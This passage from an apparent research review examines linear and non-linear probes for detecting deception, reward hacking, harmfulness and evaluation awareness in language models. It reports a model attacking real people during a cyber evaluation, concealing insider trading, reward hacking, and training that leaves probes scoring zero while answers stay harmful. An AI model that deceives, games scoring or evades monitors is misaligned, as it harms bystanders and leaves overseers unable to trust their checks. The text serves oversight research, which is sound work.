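In a more serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its answers and stated reasoning were therefore both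 poor predictors of what it would do. Reading its hidden states just before an attack might help to show whether it represented the targets as real.

But a reading can also reflect how a text looks. The months of emotional support really were synthetic, so a description such as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated" may reflect a resemblance to other synthetic text. A model could represent that resemblance without predicting that it will be graded or changing its behaviour. Noël found that a change of wording can reverse the trend in test-awareness probes, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

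The false report about the game has a different problem. The copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model, so if the hidden state contained "no tools for running code" and "a claim about runs" separately, the copy could combine them and write that the model never ran anything. The autoencoder, rather than the model under study, would then have composed the conclusion.

Anthropic could test for this with pairs of transcripts that contain the same sentence, one with a real simulation and one without. A linear probe is less able than a language model to combine facts on its own, so a probe that also separated the pairs would be better evidence. Evaluators should also give the transcript alone to another model, because Li and colleagues found that methods that read hidden states may add nothing to what the text reveals.

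### A probe for deception and a probe for reward hacking

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained their main probe on the same factual statements placed after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest. The probe scored each token of the model's response, and they averaged the scores. On their test sets, the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

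Using the same statements in both conditions is a good control, because the probe cannot separate the classes by the words of the response. The probe could still learn to detect the instruction, since attention can carry information from "dishonest" to every later token. The tests reduce this worry, as in one of them the model concealed insider trading without being told to lie.

The 1% false-alarm rate comes from chat unrelated to deception, and honest responses about fraud or secrecy may cause more false alarms. Even at 1%, most flags would be wrong if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

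Bergen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Tsatsos describes them as difference-of-means probes, like Busigin and Pinter's probe for failed assembly. The two averages they compare came from synthetic examples with and without reward hacking. The probes also worked in evaluation environments absent from their training data, so they are unlikely to have only memorised details of the synthetic examples. They could still be relying on a cue that the environments share, such as frequent mention of tests and scores.

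A useful control would keep the action the same and change the task. For example, editing a test file is cheating if the task is to repair the code it tests, but correct if the task is to repair the test itself. A probe that flags both edits has learned to detect edited test files rather than cheating.

### From token scores to one verdict

A probe gives each token a score, but an evaluator usually needs one verdict for a whole request or response. Suppose that a score above 0 counts as harmful, and that a probe gives these invented scores:

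| Token | kill | a | Python | process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The maximum is 3 and the average is 0.25, so both rules flag the phrase. The last token scores −2, so a rule that reads only that token doesn't flag it. If the user adds "in Linux" and both new tokens score −2, the average falls to −0.5 and the average rule no longer flags the phrase. The maximum stays at 3, so the maximum rule still does.

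Taking the maximum of a probe's token scores has a particular weakness in left-to-right models, where the score at "kill" can't depend on what follows. If that score is above the threshold, the rule will flag the text however it continues, because later tokens can't lower the maximum. To flag killing a person but not killing a Python process, the probe has to score "kill" below the threshold and score the noun or a later token above it only when the target is a person.

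Averaging token scores lets later tokens correct an early score, but harmless text can also dilute a dangerous phrase. If 10 tokens score 2 and the other 90 score −1, the average is −0.7. Reading only the last token avoids both misleading early scores and dilution if the model has brought the relevant information there, which it may not have done in a long response.

An evaluator can also average the hidden states first and then apply the probe. For a linear probe, this makes no difference:

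w · (average of h) + b = average of (w · h + b)

For other probes, it can matter a lot. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt and applied a polynomial, which multiplies numbers in the averaged vector together. They tested four models with up to 30 billion parameters. For some kinds of harmful prompt in some models, the polynomial was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe.

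Applying a polynomial to the average of the tokens' hidden states is useful for detecting harm, but it is poor evidence that the model composed a phrase. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) at "prevent" and (0, 1) at "attack". Multiplying the two numbers gives 0 at either token, so neither hidden state combines the words. The average of the two vectors is (0.5, 0.5), and multiplying its numbers gives 0.25. The polynomial can therefore respond to the combination even if the model never made it. To learn what the model has combined, an evaluator should apply the polynomial to single tokens.

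Oldfield and colleagues also propose a version that starts with the linear probe and adds further terms only when the result is uncertain, which saves computation on easy prompts. But a linear probe that responds to the word "kill" might classify the Python question as harmful with high confidence, and then the terms that could correct the mistake would never be computed.

### The assumptions and their tests

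The uses of hidden states described above depend on different assumptions about words and phrases.

| Assumption | Test | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The model assembled the word | Replace a rare word with a common synonym and compare the scores | Text with technical terms or unusual names |
| The phrase drives the score, not one word | Combine the same words so that none predicts the label alone | Probes for harm, deception and reward hacking |
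| The model acts on the information | Remove or swap the information and observe the behaviour | Claims about what a model knew or intended |
| The reading holds on new text | Fix the threshold, then test on new sources | Every use |

A score averaged over tokens is most vulnerable to the model failing to combine the pieces of a word into its meaning. If the tokeniser splits a chemical name into five pieces, the name contributes five scores to the average, four of them computed before the model has read the whole name. An evaluator can check whether the average stays similar when a common synonym replaces the name. Busigin and Pinter's probe for such failures could help choose which words to check, though they could validate it only on words that have their own token.

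**Phrases.** The same approach that works for "prevent an attack" can test a detector of false reports:

| | The simulation ran | The simulation did not run |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the simulation" | honest | dishonest |
| "I did not run the simulation" | dishonest | honest |

A linear probe at one token can get all four cases right only if the model has already combined the sentence with the earlier event. A probe that reacts to confident claims will fail on the bottom row. The test should also include new events and new verbs, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising simulations.

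A probe can filter harmful requests if its scores separate them from harmless ones, even if the model doesn't use the information that the probe reads. Anthropic's claims also require the model to use that information, because "the model knew that it was being tested" matters mainly if that knowledge changed what the model did.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's card for the later Mythos 5.2, which reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. A score of 6 means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. However, a judge model assigns the scores, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes behaviour.

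This objection is correct, because a judge can find a plausible connection between a description and a choice even if the model would have made the same choice without evaluation awareness. The natural test is an intervention, and Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness. As with other ablations, the effect has to be larger than that of removing random directions, and finding no effect would not settle the question.

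Evaluators have a simpler way to test the claim that a model had decided on a harmful action before it began to reason. They could replace the reasoning with an argument against the action. If the model still took the action, that would support the claim. If it didn't, the hidden state from before the reasoning recorded at most an inclination.

Anthropic took its readings of Mythos 5.1 from an early snapshot, mostly on transcripts its monitoring had already flagged. Such transcripts are a sensible place to look for problems, but they can't show how common the problems are in ordinary use. Applying the findings to the released model also assumes that later training did not change the relevant behaviour. Results on successor models suggest that further training may preserve how a probe ranks examples but not its threshold.

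A reading that finds nothing needs the same caution. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. An evaluator can make a negative result informative by including examples with a known problem and reporting how many the method finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when they gave investigating agents a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with an autoencoder did better than those without one.

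### What happens when developers train against a probe

If a probe can detect dishonesty, a developer might use its scores to train the model to be honest. But the model could learn to produce hidden states with low dishonesty scores without changing its behaviour, which would make the probe worthless for evaluation.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this for harmfulness and dishonesty. The harmfulness probes were trained on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses, and the dishonesty probes on honest responses and responses written under instructions to deceive. Every token received the label of its whole response, so even "the" in a harmful answer was labeled harmful. This makes training simple, but it makes a probe more likely to detect properties that run through an entire response, such as its topic, and the labels don't identify which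 phrase made the response harmful.

The researchers compared a single linear probe with several alternatives, including a set of 16 non-linear probes that flagged a token if any one of them did. During training, the model wrote responses and received a penalty that depended on the scores of their tokens:

penalty = average over tokens of Σ max(0, 1 + z)

Here z is a probe's score for a token, and the sum runs over the probes. A positive z means the probe classifies the token as harmful or dishonest. The penalty is zero when every score is −1 or lower. A second penalty discouraged the model from changing its answers to ordinary requests.

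When the probes stayed fixed, the penalty for harmfulness fell to zero. By the formula, this means that all the tokens in the training responses were well on the harmless side of the probes. But the model's answers to harmful requests remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who reused the original probe would have judged the model nearly perfect.

Updating the probes after each training step gave much better results. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the model kept most of its ability on other tasks. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probes. The answers stayed coherent, and the model often challenged a false premise it had previously accepted.

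In the harmlessness results, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests at the checkpoints the researchers selected. Many answers, especially from Mistral 7B, were garbled text. In one example, a Llama model that others had modified to remove its tendency to refuse was asked for a bomb tutorial. It explained that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish, then gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

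That answer is harmless, but it doesn't show how the model understood the request. The training may have changed how the model interprets "make a bomb", or the model may still represent the ordinary meaning but have learned to write about food. Comparing the hidden state at the end of the request before and after training would help separate these explanations, but the probes in the study scored only the tokens of the response.

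The researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models to test whether evaluators could still detect the two properties. The table gives the AUC on held-out responses.

| Model | Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B | Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

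The researchers argue that these results count against a rule that developers should never train on interpretability signals. The results do show that such training need not erase the difference between harmful and harmless text from a model's hidden states. But the held-out responses came from the same collections as the probes' training data, and the finished model had not written them. A new probe might separate those responses well and still miss a harmful or dishonest response that the model writes after training.

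A stricter test would collect the remaining failures, such as cases where Qwen3-14B still contradicted its beliefs, and measure how many a new probe detects at a threshold chosen beforehand. Developers who train against probes would also need to keep some labelled examples out of the whole process. Otherwise, the evaluator's new probe may learn the same cues the model has already learned to avoid.
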